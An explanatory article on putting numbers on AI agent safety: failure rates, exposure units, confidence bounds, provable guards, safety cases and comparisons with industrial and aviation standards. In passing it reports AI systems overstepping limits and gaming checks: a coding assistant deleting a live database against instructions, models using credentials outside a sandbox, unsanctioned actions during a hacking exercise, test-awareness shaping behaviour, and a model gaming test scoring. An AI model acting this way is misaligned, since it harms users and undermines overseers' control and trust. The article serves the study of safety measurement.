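# Measuring and bounding the safety of AI agents: metrics, mathematical guarantees and standard benchmarks

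## What a quantitative safety claim about an AI agent says

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task over several steps by calling tools, which are programs that let it search a database, send an email, run code or move money. A quantitative safety claim about an agent puts a number on how often it will do a particular harm. An example is "Fewer than one in 100,000 of this agent's tasks involve deleting files that the user wanted to keep." "This agent is low risk" doesn't qualify, because it gives no rate. Engineers of aircraft and other critical systems have long made such quantitative claims. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) gives the example of a probability of failure below one in a billion per hour.

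The word "agent" has no agreed definition, as Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) acknowledges. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, counted any AI system with tools that let it take actions as an agent for that study. The definition above is slightly narrower because the tools that matter for safety are those that change something outside the model.

### Why an agent is harder to measure than a chatbot

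A chatbot takes in a message and returns text. A tester can collect a few thousand messages, read the replies and count the bad ones, and a person usually has to act on a bad reply before it causes harm. A travel company might use the same model as an agent. A customer asks how much she would get back if she cancelled her flight. The model looks up the booking, reads the fare rules and then calls the cancellation tool instead of answering her. The airline resells the seat within the hour. A tester who read only the agent's messages might find nothing wrong.

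Part of the difficulty is that agents take many steps. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide to testing agents, warns that their mistakes can propagate and compound. An agent that makes a mistake in one step out of 1,000 will make at least one mistake in about 3% of 30-step tasks. This calculation assumes that errors are independent, but they often aren't. An agent that misreads a fare rule at step four will probably act on that misreading at step nine.

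The same agent can also behave differently when it gets the same task twice. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents built on 15 models each task five times. Where a model allowed it, they removed the deliberate randomness in its choice of words by setting the temperature to zero, but the outcomes still varied. Agents that could solve a task often failed on some of the attempts. Rounding in the hardware's arithmetic or the load on the server can be enough to change what a model does. So one run without a failure is weak evidence even about the task tested. By contrast, classical arguments in safety engineering depend on the same inputs producing the same outputs, as Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*.

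An agent can also change things outside the conversation. In Anthropic's example, a flight-booking agent may tell the customer that her flight is booked, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. To check that, a tester has to build a database for the agent to change. Some changes are permanent. Rabanser and colleagues cite two incidents from real use. Replit's coding assistant deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it, and OpenAI's Operator made a purchase without the user's confirmation.

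Anthropic had Claude classify 998,481 tool calls from its customers' traffic. Only 0.8% appeared irreversible, and 73% appeared to have a human in the loop in some way. These figures are mildly reassuring, but 0.8% of the sample is still about 8,000 actions. Nearly half of the calls came from software engineering, so the average is a poor guide to an agent whose whole job is moving money. Claude also had to judge each call from limited context, and Anthropic could not tell whether some of the actions were simulated. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities Risks and Safeguards* cites the report's prediction that agents' greater autonomy will make it harder for people to step in before a failure does harm.

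A developer can't test a model as a chatbot and assume that its refusal rate will be the same when it acts as an agent. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that agents often comply with harmful requests more readily than the same models do in conversation.

### An invented agent with a million tasks a year

Suppose a travel company's customer-service agent can issue refunds and change bookings. It handles 1,000,000 tasks a year, where a task is one customer's request from first message to last. It must not make an irreversible transaction that the customer did not authorise. This example is invented, and its figures are round to keep the arithmetic easy.

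The set-up is close to one that researchers use. *τ-bench* (2024) tests an agent that handles customers' requests under a written policy, with a second language model playing the customer. *τ-bench* acknowledges that its scoring can give full marks to a run in which the agent issued a return without the customer's explicit confirmation, in breach of the policy. This is a minor flaw in a test of whether agents get the job done, but such a breach is the one thing the travel company needed the test to catch.

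A *run* is one attempt by an agent at one task, including every step and tool call it made. Researchers also call it a trial, a trajectory or a trace. The *harmful event* is the outcome that a safety claim is about, and it needs a precise definition. The definition "an irreversible transaction that the customer did not authorise" leaves unclear whether a customer who writes "just sort it out" has authorised a rebooking, and whether a refund in vouchers is irreversible if a supervisor can turn it into cash the next day. Here, a transaction is irreversible if the company cannot put the customer back where she was, and authorised only if she agreed to that particular transaction earlier in the same run. Under these definitions, "just sort it out" does not authorise any transaction, and the voucher refund is reversible.

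The *judge* is the person, program or model that applies the definition to each run to decide whether the run contained a harmful event. Anthropic's guide suggests that test tasks should be worded so that two experts, working separately, would reach the same verdict. This check works just as well for definitions of harmful events.

*Exposure* is the unit for counting opportunities for harm, and the *failure rate* is the probability of the harmful event per unit of exposure. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, complain that developers and operators rarely record exposure for AI systems, so published failure counts can't be converted into rates. Three unauthorised cancellations in a month are a much bigger problem if the agent handled 800 tasks than if it handled 80,000. The choice of unit also affects how safe a rate sounds. For an agent that makes ten tool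 calls per task, one event in 10,000 tasks is the same rate as one in 100,000 tool calls, though the second sounds ten times safer. The invented agent's unit of exposure is the task, so a failure rate of one in 10,000 means about 100 harmful events a year.

*Severity* is how bad a harmful event is, on a stated scale. Rabanser and colleagues score violations at 0.25, 0.5 or 1 for low, medium and high; a travel company might prefer the money that the customer loses. *Risk* is then probability times severity, a formula that they take from a 1981 paper by Kaplan and Garrick:

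risk per task = P(harmful event) × average severity when the event occurs

If the agent fails in one task in 10,000 and the average loss is $200, the risk is 2 cents a task, or $20,000 a year for a million tasks. An agent that fails once in 1,000,000 tasks and costs the customer $20,000 each time carries the same risk. Most people would want to tell these two agents apart, but they can't do so from the risk figure alone. For a related reason, Rabanser and colleagues kept safety out of their overall reliability score, because an agent that is harmless 99% of the time and catastrophic 1% of the time can still have an acceptable average.

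### Four readings of "no failure in 10,000 tests"

Suppose the company runs its agent on 10,000 test tasks and the judge finds no harmful event. People draw at least four different conclusions from this kind of result and switch between them without noticing.

The most modest claim is an *observed frequency*, such as 0 failures in 10,000 runs. It describes those runs accurately if the judge missed no failures, and it would stay true even if the agent failed on the next task.

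An *estimate* is a best guess at the failure rate across all runs, including future ones. Dividing failures by runs gives zero after 10,000 clean tests, but it would also give zero after ten, which are much weaker evidence of safety. Laplace's rule of succession adds one imaginary failure and one imaginary success to the tally, which gives 1 in 10,002. Two respectable methods therefore give estimates of zero and about 100 harmful events a year from the same data. Neither estimate includes a margin for bad luck in the sample.

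The margin comes from a *statistical upper bound*, a value that the failure rate does not exceed, under stated assumptions and at a stated confidence level. For 10,000 clean runs the 95% upper bound is about 3 in 10,000, because an agent that failed at that rate would still pass all 10,000 independent tests about one time in twenty. Even with no failures in testing, the travel company can rule out only rates above about 300 unauthorised irreversible transactions a year, so it cannot rule out 250. At 99% confidence, the same tests give a looser bound of about 460 a year.

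The *confidence level* is how often the method would give a correct bound if the sampling were repeated. It is not the probability that this particular agent's failure rate lies below this particular bound. To calculate that probability, one must also specify how plausible different failure rates seemed before testing. Bloomfield and Rushby use "confidence" to mean a subjective probability that the whole assessment is right, so an assessor who is 95% confident expects to be wrong one time in twenty. This probability accounts for the chance that the judge could not detect some kind of failure or that the test tasks were too easy, whereas the statistical confidence level is calculated on the assumption that neither is the case.

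The bound depends heavily on those assumptions. The runs must be independent, so running 2,000 tasks five times each does not give 10,000 independent samples of customer requests. The *test distribution*, the mix of situations the agent meets in testing, must also match the *deployment distribution*, the mix it meets in use. For example, if no simulated customer changes her mind halfway through, the bound does not cover customers who do.

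A *proof* starts from a *specification* rather than from test runs. The specification states the permitted behaviour exactly enough for a program to check, and the proof covers every case that meets its assumptions. Suppose the company's engineers put a small program between the agent and the booking system, and the program blocks every irreversible transaction unless the customer has pressed a button confirming that exact transaction. If they can prove that the program does this, and if the agent has no other route to the booking system, the harmful event cannot happen, however many tasks the agent performs and however badly the model behaves. Bloomfield and Rushby call such a program a guard, and think it appropriate where a right answer is hard to produce but easier to check.

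The 10,000 clean tests add nothing to that deduction. They are evidence only about its assumptions, such as that there is no second route to the booking system or that the program's list of irreversible transactions is complete. Even for these the evidence is weak, since in most runs the model will never have attempted anything that the guard needed to block. But one harmful event in testing would show that some assumption is false. Experience in aviation suggests looking for errors in the assumptions. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, no accident of a modern aircraft has come from a failure to check the system against its safety requirements. The failures came from the requirements themselves, as in the fatal Boeing 737 crashes, where nobody had dealt properly with the hazard of a single faulty sensor.

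### The argument around the number

*Assurance* is the work of giving people good grounds to trust a system, usually by producing a *safety case*. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) describe a safety case as a structured and defensible argument that a system is safe enough to deploy in a given context. Lee and colleagues divide such a case into claims, evidence, and the arguments that connect them. For the travel company, the claim might be that the agent makes unauthorised irreversible transactions in no more than a tolerated fraction of tasks. Somebody has to choose that fraction by weighing the harm against the benefits. The evidence is the record of 10,000 runs. Bloomfield and Rushby would call "we ran 10,000 tests and saw no harmful event" the measured claim, and "the failure rate in use is below 3 in 10,000" the useful claim. A one-line calculation turns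 the first into the second. Most of the work in making the case is showing that the calculation applies, which requires that the test customers resemble the real ones, that the judge can recognise an unauthorised cancellation, and that the company tested the same agent it plans to deploy.

A quantitative safety claim cannot be about the model alone, because safety is a property of a system in its surroundings. Bloomfield and Rushby observe that the US aviation regulator certifies aircraft, engines and propellers, but never certifies software separately from its role in a specific aeroplane. AI developers do not yet meet that standard. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), OpenAI describes safety cases as "an aspirational north star" and doubts that they can easily become as rigorous for AI models as they are for aviation or nuclear power.

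The evidence also goes out of date. Pan and colleagues hold that it stays valid only while the operating conditions remain materially the same, and that a change of prompt, model, tool or policy calls for retesting whatever the change affects. Lee and colleagues point out that developers sometimes update models without notice, so a company that rents its model may not learn of the change. After such an update, the travel company's 10,000 clean runs come from an agent it no longer operates.

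## Why researchers want numbers in place of verbal assurances

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026. It is the same underlying model as the public Fable 5.2 with looser safeguards, and organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research have to apply for access, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Anthropic rated the risk of unsafe behaviour by the model in high-stakes settings as "low". It also reported that Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside a deliberately weakened sandbox (a computing environment meant to contain a model) in 3.1% of test scenarios. The rate was 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 39% for the earlier Mythos 5, as Help Net Security reported in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

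Between Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.2, the rate in the sandbox test fell more than twelvefold, but Anthropic's verbal rating of the risk rose from "very low" to "low". Anthropic considered the risk "very low" when Mythos 5 came out, although the summary of its system card, the report on a model's tests that a developer publishes at release, gave the rating as "low" until Anthropic (2026) corrected the mistake on 25 June. In September Anthropic raised the rating to "low" for Mythos 5.1, citing its greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 kept the rating at "low", and it stayed there for Mythos 5.2.

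Anthropic's verbal assessment and the percentage are compatible because they cover different things. The assessment is a judgement about the risk of catastrophe across the model's uses, based on how capable the model is, how good its safeguards are and how much Anthropic thinks it may have missed. The percentage covers one behaviour in one artificial test, and doesn't show how often the model would behave the same way in actual use or how much harm would follow.

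But the percentage lets a reader check whether a difference could be due to chance. The drop from 39% to 3.1% would be far too large for that even if each model had faced only 100 independent scenarios, while a gap as small as that between 3.1% and 3.3% could easily be chance even with 1,000. A reader can also ask whether Mythos 5.2 behaved better because it recognised a test. In 43% of transcripts from a separate set of automated audits, Anthropic found signs inside the model that such recognition had shaped a concrete choice. The LessWrong contributor cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, complains that the system card gives almost no estimate of the effect's size or even its direction.

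### What a reader cannot do with "very low"

Anthropic wrote that the overall risk from Mythos Preview, an earlier model, was "very low, but higher than for previous models". That could mean a tenth higher or a hundred times higher, and a regulator tracking how fast the risk is growing needs to know which. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who reviews system cards at length, thinks the ratings come down to "a function of vibes". According to *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic gathers a great deal of data and then decides whether the new model has crossed a threshold. Mowshowitz thinks most of these decisions are good, and he tentatively agrees with "low" for Mythos 5.2. But he asks what higher number would have triggered the threshold for biological risks.

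It is also hard to show that a verbal rating was wrong. In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported on a hacking exercise that it had set Mythos 5 with internet access. In nine of the 43 runs the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Did this refute "very low"? No catastrophe had happened, so strictly speaking it didn't, and a defender of the rating could say the same after the next incident. Suppose Anthropic had instead predicted unsanctioned actions in fewer than 1% of such runs. A model with a 1% rate would produce nine or more in 43 independent runs less than once in a billion attempts, so everyone would know that the prediction had failed. (Nine in 43 is no guide to ordinary use, since the model ran without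 its usual cybersecurity safeguards.)

The travel company can also multiply a failure rate by a million tasks to estimate the total number of failures, which it can't do with a verbal rating. Bloomfield and Rushby warn that minor risks may become intolerable when AI repeats them on a vast scale. A company that knows only that the risk per task is "low" can't tell whether it has reached that point.

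Verbal probabilities are also hard to combine. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, relies on several of them. It calls severe, pervasive misalignment that Anthropic does not know about "very unlikely", where misalignment means that a model acts against its developer's intentions. It also says that catastrophic harm from such misalignment is "somewhat likely to be mitigated". Two readers could both believe they agree with Anthropic, yet reasonably interpret these phrases differently. A reader who takes them to mean 1% and 75% will put the chance of unmitigated harm at no more than 0.25%. A reader who takes them to mean 5% and 60% will put it at no more than 2%, a limit eight times as high.

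### The proposal to hold AI to engineering standards

The demand for numerical guarantees took its present form in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024), a position paper by 17 researchers, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. The paper argues that AI systems as safety-critical as aircraft, nuclear power plants or medical devices should meet standards at least as strict as theirs, and that above some level of risk, developers should have to show that their systems do. Society could then set the required level of safety as a *societal risk curve*, a limit on how many times a year events of each size may happen. In a crude version for the travel company, the yearly limit might be ten customer losses above $1,000 but only one above $10,000.

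Dalrymple and colleagues were reacting to the usual practice of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Red-teaming can find real faults, but it can't show that a model has none, because testers may have missed some. OpenAI spent several months evaluating ChatGPT in great detail, yet users bypassed its safety precautions within a day of its release.

Dalrymple and colleagues compare AI with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, whereas the later failure rate was below 0.4% per decade. These figures only recorded the improvement, which came from better theory. The researchers likewise want AI developers to calculate guarantees from a mathematical model of the system's surroundings, because any bound based on tests depends on the tests resembling actual use.

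Their simplest example of a quantitative claim comes from testing. If an autonomous car drives a million miles without its test driver stepping in, they conclude that its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles. "Probably" is fairly weak here, because a car that failed at exactly that rate would still have a 37% chance of covering a million miles without a failure, and the 95% upper bound is about three failures per million miles. They add that even this inference might not hold if human drivers became more aggressive around such cars.

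In April 2025 more than 100 researchers, officials and company staff from 11 countries met in Singapore to agree on priorities for safety research. The resulting *Singapore Consensus* (2025) cites Dalrymple and colleagues, and suggests that quantitative bounds on risk could provide assurances like those for jet engines and nuclear reactors. This support is not fully independent, since Bengio, Russell and Max Tegmark contributed to both documents, but its contributors also included people from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

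The 2026 revision, which followed a second meeting in May, keeps the comparison with jet engines and reactors but is less optimistic about the prospects. It drops the 2025 text's separate section titled "Guaranteed safety by design" and says that current methods are not common or practical for frontier systems (the most capable models). Both versions acknowledge that nobody can yet use these techniques to give strong assurances about how such models behave.

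### What the standards for plant and aircraft actually require

IEC 61508 is an international standard for electronic safety systems, such as one that shuts down a chemical plant when the pressure gets too high. It defines four safety integrity levels (SILs), each with a permitted range for dangerous failures. The unit used for this range depends on how often the safety function is needed.

| Level | Called on at most once a year: probability of failure per call | Called on more often, or continuously: failures per hour |
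|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 billion to 1 in 100 million |

The travel company's 10,000 clean tests gave an upper bound of 3 failures in 10,000 tasks. The agent handles about 114 tasks an hour, so the right-hand column applies. At the upper bound, it would fail about once every 29 hours, roughly 3,400 times the highest rate that SIL 1 allows. Someone who used the middle column by mistake could advertise the same agent as "SIL 3". Nobody would apply IEC 61508 to airline refunds, but anyone who borrows an industrial target also has to use its unit, which in this case is failures per hour.

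Aviation regulators also use verbal ratings, but they attach numbers to them, so others can check an engineer's claim that a failure is "remote". For large aircraft, a catastrophic failure condition, which usually means the loss of the aircraft and many deaths, must be "extremely improbable". The American and European guidance on this rule (AC 25.1309 and AMC 25.1309) defines that as a probability of about one in a billion or less per flight hour. "Extremely remote" covers probabilities from there up to one in ten million, and "remote" covers those from one in ten million to one in 100,000.

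The one-in-a-billion target came from a rough calculation. Serious accidents had been happening about once per million flight hours, and about a tenth of them came from faults in the aircraft's systems, which is about one per ten million hours. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse. They assumed an aircraft had about 100 possible catastrophic failure conditions and divided that rate by 100. The target therefore applies to each failure condition separately, so an aircraft could meet it and still have a catastrophic system failure about once in ten million hours.

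Nobody demonstrates such a rate by testing the software, because at 95% confidence this would take three billion hours without a failure, or 1,000 aircraft flying non-stop for 342 years. Developers of aircraft software normally follow the DO-178C standard, which sets objectives for how they plan, write, review and test the code. Software whose failure could be catastrophic has 71 objectives. DO-178C gives no guidance on software error rates, on the grounds that the available estimation methods are not trustworthy enough. IEC 61508 sets numerical limits for random hardware failures, but for software it mostly recommends design and testing techniques, with stricter recommendations at higher safety integrity levels.

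So the famous number is a target for a function of the aircraft, and the evidence that the software meets its share of that target is mainly that engineers followed a disciplined process. Bloomfield and Rushby describe the checking as slow, expensive and quite elementary, with very little formal proof. AI developers can't just copy this process, because it depends on engineers understanding how the code works. They have to treat a language model as a black box and attack it or test it at random, which Bloomfield and Rushby think gives very low confidence.

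### False precision, gamed targets and the wrong risks

A number can look far more certain than the evidence behind it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for cases in which Claude models had broken into real systems during cybersecurity tests. The first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents, or one in 47,000. A fourth was found in transcripts that this search had missed, and a wider scan of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious. Dividing all four incidents by the size of the wider scan gives a rate of about one in 120 million. Both rates are arithmetically correct, so someone who wanted to reassure the public could truthfully quote the second. But the wider scan flagged only 9.2 million transcripts for a closer look at possible internet access, so most of the 481 million probably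 gave the model no chance to break into anything.

The *Singapore Consensus* of 2025 found that measurements of AI risk lacked standardisation, repeatability and precision. The remedy is to publish the number of incidents, the exposure and the assumptions along with the rate, so that others can recalculate it. A developer who just calls incidents "rare" faces the same doubts about exposure but doesn't have to mention them.

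Targets also encourage gaming. The travel company could halve its reported failure rate by counting each customer's request as two tasks, or improve its test results by choosing easy customers. Models can game targets too. The Consensus describes one that looked for weaknesses in the scoring of its programming work, wrote "let's hack", and found solutions that passed the tests without solving the problems. Fixing the definitions in advance, keeping the test tasks secret and having an outsider do the counting all help, but none is a complete defence. Still, a verbal rating is even easier to game, because its author can decide what "low" means after seeing the results.

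The complaint that people will measure the wrong thing is harder to answer. The Consensus notes that insurers' methods work well for harms with a price but can miss those that arise when several risks interact. Bloomfield and Rushby put "addresses the wrong risks" first among the ways AI assurance might go wrong. They divide the engineering of a critical system into eight steps and find that the Guaranteed Safe AI proposal explicitly covers three: describing the environment, stating the safety requirements and verifying that the system meets them. It leaves out the analysis of hazards, the check that the requirements deal with all of them, and the overall safety case, which in their experience are the hardest steps and the most likely to fail. The travel company could prove that its agent never makes an unauthorised transaction and still discover that the agent reads out one customer's passport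 number to another, because someone has to identify that risk before a proof can cover it.

Bloomfield and Rushby accept numbers, and they complain that AI evaluation lacks theories that would justify quantified confidence. But where both are available, they rank an argument from design above an argument from probability. A civil nuclear reactor cannot explode like a bomb because its core does not contain enough fissile material. This is much more convincing than a calculation that a core with enough material would very rarely melt into the wrong shape. Similarly, an AI travel agent with no access to the cancellation tool cannot wrongly cancel a booking, and the company doesn't need a failure rate to show this.

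They also warn that everyday development methods cannot reach extreme targets, however hard people try. A rate of one failure in a billion hours is outside any individual's experience, and reaching it takes different engineering and a huge investment in assurance. This is a reason to doubt anyone who promises aircraft-grade figures for a language model. The warning matters less to the travel company, which might accept ten bad transactions a year, or one in 100,000 tasks. About 300,000 independent, representative test runs without a failure would support that rate at 95% confidence.

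### Who is asking for evidence

By 2025, regulations such as the European Union's and the commitments of developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google already required rigorous risk assessments, as the *Singapore Consensus* noted. The White House went further on 3 December 2026, announcing that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

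Internal controls govern how a company runs itself. Depending on what the standards end up requiring, an auditor might find a developer fully compliant even though nobody had stated how often its agents do harm. Certifiers of aircraft software also rely on process, but they have decades of flight records to show that the process works.

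## Stating the claim and setting a tolerable failure rate

An auditor couldn't check the claim "the agent handles payments safely" because it doesn't define an unsafe payment or give a failure rate. A testable claim has seven parts. The right-hand column of this table, read from top to bottom, is the travel company's version.

| Part | The travel company's claim |
|---|---|
| System | Version 3.2 of the booking agent, with its current model, prompt, policy and tools, |
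| Harmful event | makes at least one irreversible transaction that the customer did not authorise |
| Rate | in no more than 1 in 100,000 |
| Exposure unit | tasks, each being one customer's request from first message to last, |
| Conditions of use | when customers write in English about their own existing bookings. |
| Confidence | The tests support this at 95% confidence, |
| Period of validity | and the claim lapses on 30 June 2027, or earlier if the model, prompt, policy or tools change. |

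The company can't make this claim yet. Its 10,000 test runs without a failure support only an upper limit of 3 failures per 10,000 runs, which is 30 times too high.

The system comes first because changing any part of it can make the evidence out of date. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026), a proposed method for deciding whether to deploy an AI system, would limit retesting by giving each piece of evidence an expiry date and a list of the components it depends on. If the travel company rewrote the agent's prompt, it would have to repeat its tests of how the agent asks for consent. It could keep its test of a refund limit on the server, because the limit works the same way whatever the model writes. This takes less work than repeating every test after each change, but the company has to know which components each test depends on, and Srivastava acknowledges that the method has no empirical validation.

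Conditions of use are easier to list for a booking agent than for one that browses the web, which may encounter pages and instructions that nobody foresaw, as Rabanser and colleagues note. Even for the booking agent, the claim above doesn't cover a customer who writes in Portuguese. Lee and colleagues describe a stronger claim, that the system also detects when it has left its tested limits and moves to a safe state, for instance by handing over to a person. The company would then need evidence that the agent notices when a message is in Portuguese, which is easy to detect, and when a customer is asking about somebody else's booking, which is harder.

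### Most agent benchmarks state no checkable rule

Researchers often leave the harmful event undefined. In *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, Hong, She and colleagues (2026) reviewed 80 benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) for the safety or security of agents and found that 85% stated no verifiable requirement. In 61%, the agent received no safety rules. Another 24% set only goals, such as refusing "anything unsafe", without saying what counts as unsafe. Seven benchmarks (9%) had checkable rules, such as one that forbids an airline agent to help with a cancellation once the customer has flown any part of the trip. The other five gave too little information to classify.

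Without a written rule, contradictions are easy to miss. CRMArenaPro tests agents that work with sales records. In one of its tasks, a user asks whether a potential customer is worth pursuing, "considering recent discussions", and the agent should refuse on privacy grounds. In another, the user asks almost the same question "after assessing recent discussions", and the agent should answer.

Some tests may be meant to measure the agent's own judgement. Under AgentHarm's scoring, agents should refuse to forge a passport even if they haven't been instructed to put safety first, and few people would object. But such tests don't help a company decide which refunds need approval. All five benchmarks with rules that applied across tasks were for agents with a narrow job, like the travel company's, so such rules are feasible for narrow agents. Yet the other 20 benchmarks for narrow agents lacked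 them.

### How the exposure unit changes the number

Dividing event counts by exposure can change which system looks safest. Pan and colleagues studied 479 occasions when test cars from four companies left autonomous mode on California's roads, and found that the companies ranked differently by total than by rate per mile. Comparing severe outcomes takes far more exposure, and *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) puts the distance needed to show a difference between automated vehicles at hundreds of millions of miles.

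For an agent, the choice is often between steps and tasks. If the probability of a harmful event at each step is p, the probability of at least one in n steps is

1 − (1 − p)^n

Here (1 − p)^n is the chance that all n steps pass without harm. If p is 1 in 10,000 and n is 200, that chance is about 98%, so about 2% of tasks contain a harmful event. If the travel company's tasks take ten steps each, the same per-step rate would give about 1,000 harmful tasks a year. To limit harm to 1 in 100,000 tasks, the company would need a per-step rate of 1 in a million, and an agent with 200-step tasks would need a rate of 1 in 20 million.

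The formula assumes that each step carries the same risk whatever happened before it. If failures cluster in the same runs, fewer tasks contain a failure. In the extreme case, one run in 10,000 goes wrong at every step and the rest never do, so the failure rate is 1 in 10,000 both per step and per task. The probability per task can't exceed n × p, which is 2% here, however the steps depend on each other. So if p is the true average over the steps of real runs, assuming independence gives almost the worst case.

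But a tester may have measured p on steps that each began from a clean state, whereas steps in a real run inherit earlier mistakes. In *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), models reasoning step by step made an error 3.1% of the time after a correct step and 8.9% of the time after a wrong one. Mistakes can also persist. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), Wang, Wen and colleagues had Claude annotate 95 failed runs by teams of agents. The original mistake typically occurred about a fifth of the way through the run. In 72% of the runs, evidence against the mistake appeared before the failure, and in 88% of those, no agent acted on it.

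Suppose the travel agent's risk of failure is one in a million per step, but in 1% of tasks it misreads a fare rule at the start, which makes every step 100 times as risky. Its failure rate per task then roughly doubles, from 1 in 100,000 to 2 in 100,000. A tester who checked only single steps with no earlier mistakes would miss this increase.

The formula can also be too pessimistic. In *APIFlow-Bench* (2026), GPT-5.5 passed single segments of a workflow 94.9% of the time, which predicts a 35% pass rate for chains of 20. The actual rate was 72.7%, probably in part because the benchmark did not check every intermediate result. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, treats the independence of errors as a useful starting assumption rather than a law, because long runs tend either to go well or to derail badly. Both works are mainly about whether agents finish their tasks,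 so they don't show whether the formula overestimates or underestimates the rate of harm. A company that can test whole tasks should measure the rate per task directly.

Measuring harm per step can also make an agent look safer when it is only less efficient. Wang and colleagues note that repeated failures can stretch a task from 20 operations to 80. If the harm per task stays the same, the harm per step falls to a quarter. Steps also differ greatly in how much damage they can do. In one run, an agent had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner a question. It renamed the account it was using "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else and waited 81 turns for a reply. All the damage came from the only two of its 98 actions that changed anything outside the agent.

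### From ten events a year to 1 in 100,000

The tolerated rate is the number of harmful events people will accept in a year, divided by the exposure in that year. Accepting 10 events in 1,000,000 tasks gives a rate of 1 in 100,000. If the company's business doubles, the same rate allows 20 events a year, so the company has to decide whether to limit each customer's risk or the yearly total.

The company must also decide whether ten events a year is an average or a maximum. An agent with a failure rate of exactly 1 in 100,000 would cause more than ten events in about 42% of years, if the events are independent. The company would need a rate of about 1 in 162,000 to have no more than ten events in 95% of years.

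Financial regulators set tolerated failure rates. Under EU rules, a payment firm can skip an extra identity check on low-risk online payments if its fraud rate is no higher than a reference figure. For card payments, the European Commission's *Annex to the Commission Delegated Regulation* (2017) set this figure at 0.13% for payments up to €100, 0.06% up to €250 and 0.01% up to €500. Under the regulation's chapter on *Exemptions from Strong Customer Authentication*, firms divide the value of fraudulent payments by the value of all payments over a rolling 90 days, and auditors check the result. Because the rate is based on value, one €400 fraud counts as much as ten of €40. The travel company could copy the stricter limits for larger sums and the fixed counting period. The percentages themselves are a poor guide because they measure fraud, not mistakes by a firm's own software.

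### A separate limit on severe events

Expected harm, or probability times severity, is misleading when a few events cause most of the damage. Pan and colleagues think this is common among agents. Suppose the travel agent makes ten unauthorised transactions a year that cost customers $200 each, and about once a century it cancels every booking of a large tour operator, at a cost of $2 million. The unauthorised transactions add $2,000 a year to expected harm, and the cancellations add $20,000. In about 99 years out of 100, the company would see only the $2,000 and underestimate expected harm by a factor of 11.

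Even if the company calculates expected harm correctly, it could halve the number of $200 mistakes and let the disaster become 5% more likely without raising that average. A separate limit on severe events, as on a societal risk curve, prevents this trade-off. The company might tolerate ten unauthorised transactions a year but only one per decade that costs more than $10,000, which is 1 in 10 million tasks. This limit also covers a task in which the agent cancels 500 bookings, which the main claim counts as a single event.

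An agent that just met the stricter limit would still have a 9.5% chance of at least one severe event in any year. Supporting the claim that it meets this limit with tests alone would take about 30 million runs without a severe event, so the company would do better to cap what the agent can refund or cancel in one task. Srivastava would still class a large refund as high-consequence with such a cap in place, so that the cap gets proper scrutiny.

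### Linking a model's behaviour to harm in the world

For the travel company, few steps separate a mistake from harm. Srivastava splits expected loss into the probability that the system goes wrong, the probability that harm follows despite the controls, and the severity of that harm. If the agent attempts an unauthorised transaction in 1 in 1,000 tasks and a confirmation check stops 99% of the attempts, 1 in 100,000 tasks ends in harm. The 99% figure needs its own evidence, from tests in which the agent actually attempts a forbidden action.

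The path from hazard to harm is much longer when the worry is that criminals will use a model to attack a hospital's computers. Risk modelling tries to trace that path. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) define risk modelling as building scenarios that lead from a hazard to harm and then estimating how likely and severe each one is.

SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management, published a comparison of two approaches in September 2026. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) also drew on a workshop with 22 experts. Members of the team had helped design both approaches, so the comparison comes from insiders, though from both sides.

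In one approach, analysts define scenarios, each with an attacker, a target and a method, and use past data to estimate how often such attacks happen, how often they succeed and how much damage they do. Experts then use a model's benchmark scores to estimate how access to it would change each figure. For example, if there were 100 attacks a year, 5% succeeded and each success did $1 million of damage, the yearly damage would be $5 million. If access to the model raised the number of attacks to 150 and the success rate to 8%, the damage would be $12 million, so the model would account for $7 million of it. In practice, the experts give ranges, and a computer samples from them many times to produce a range for the yearly damage.

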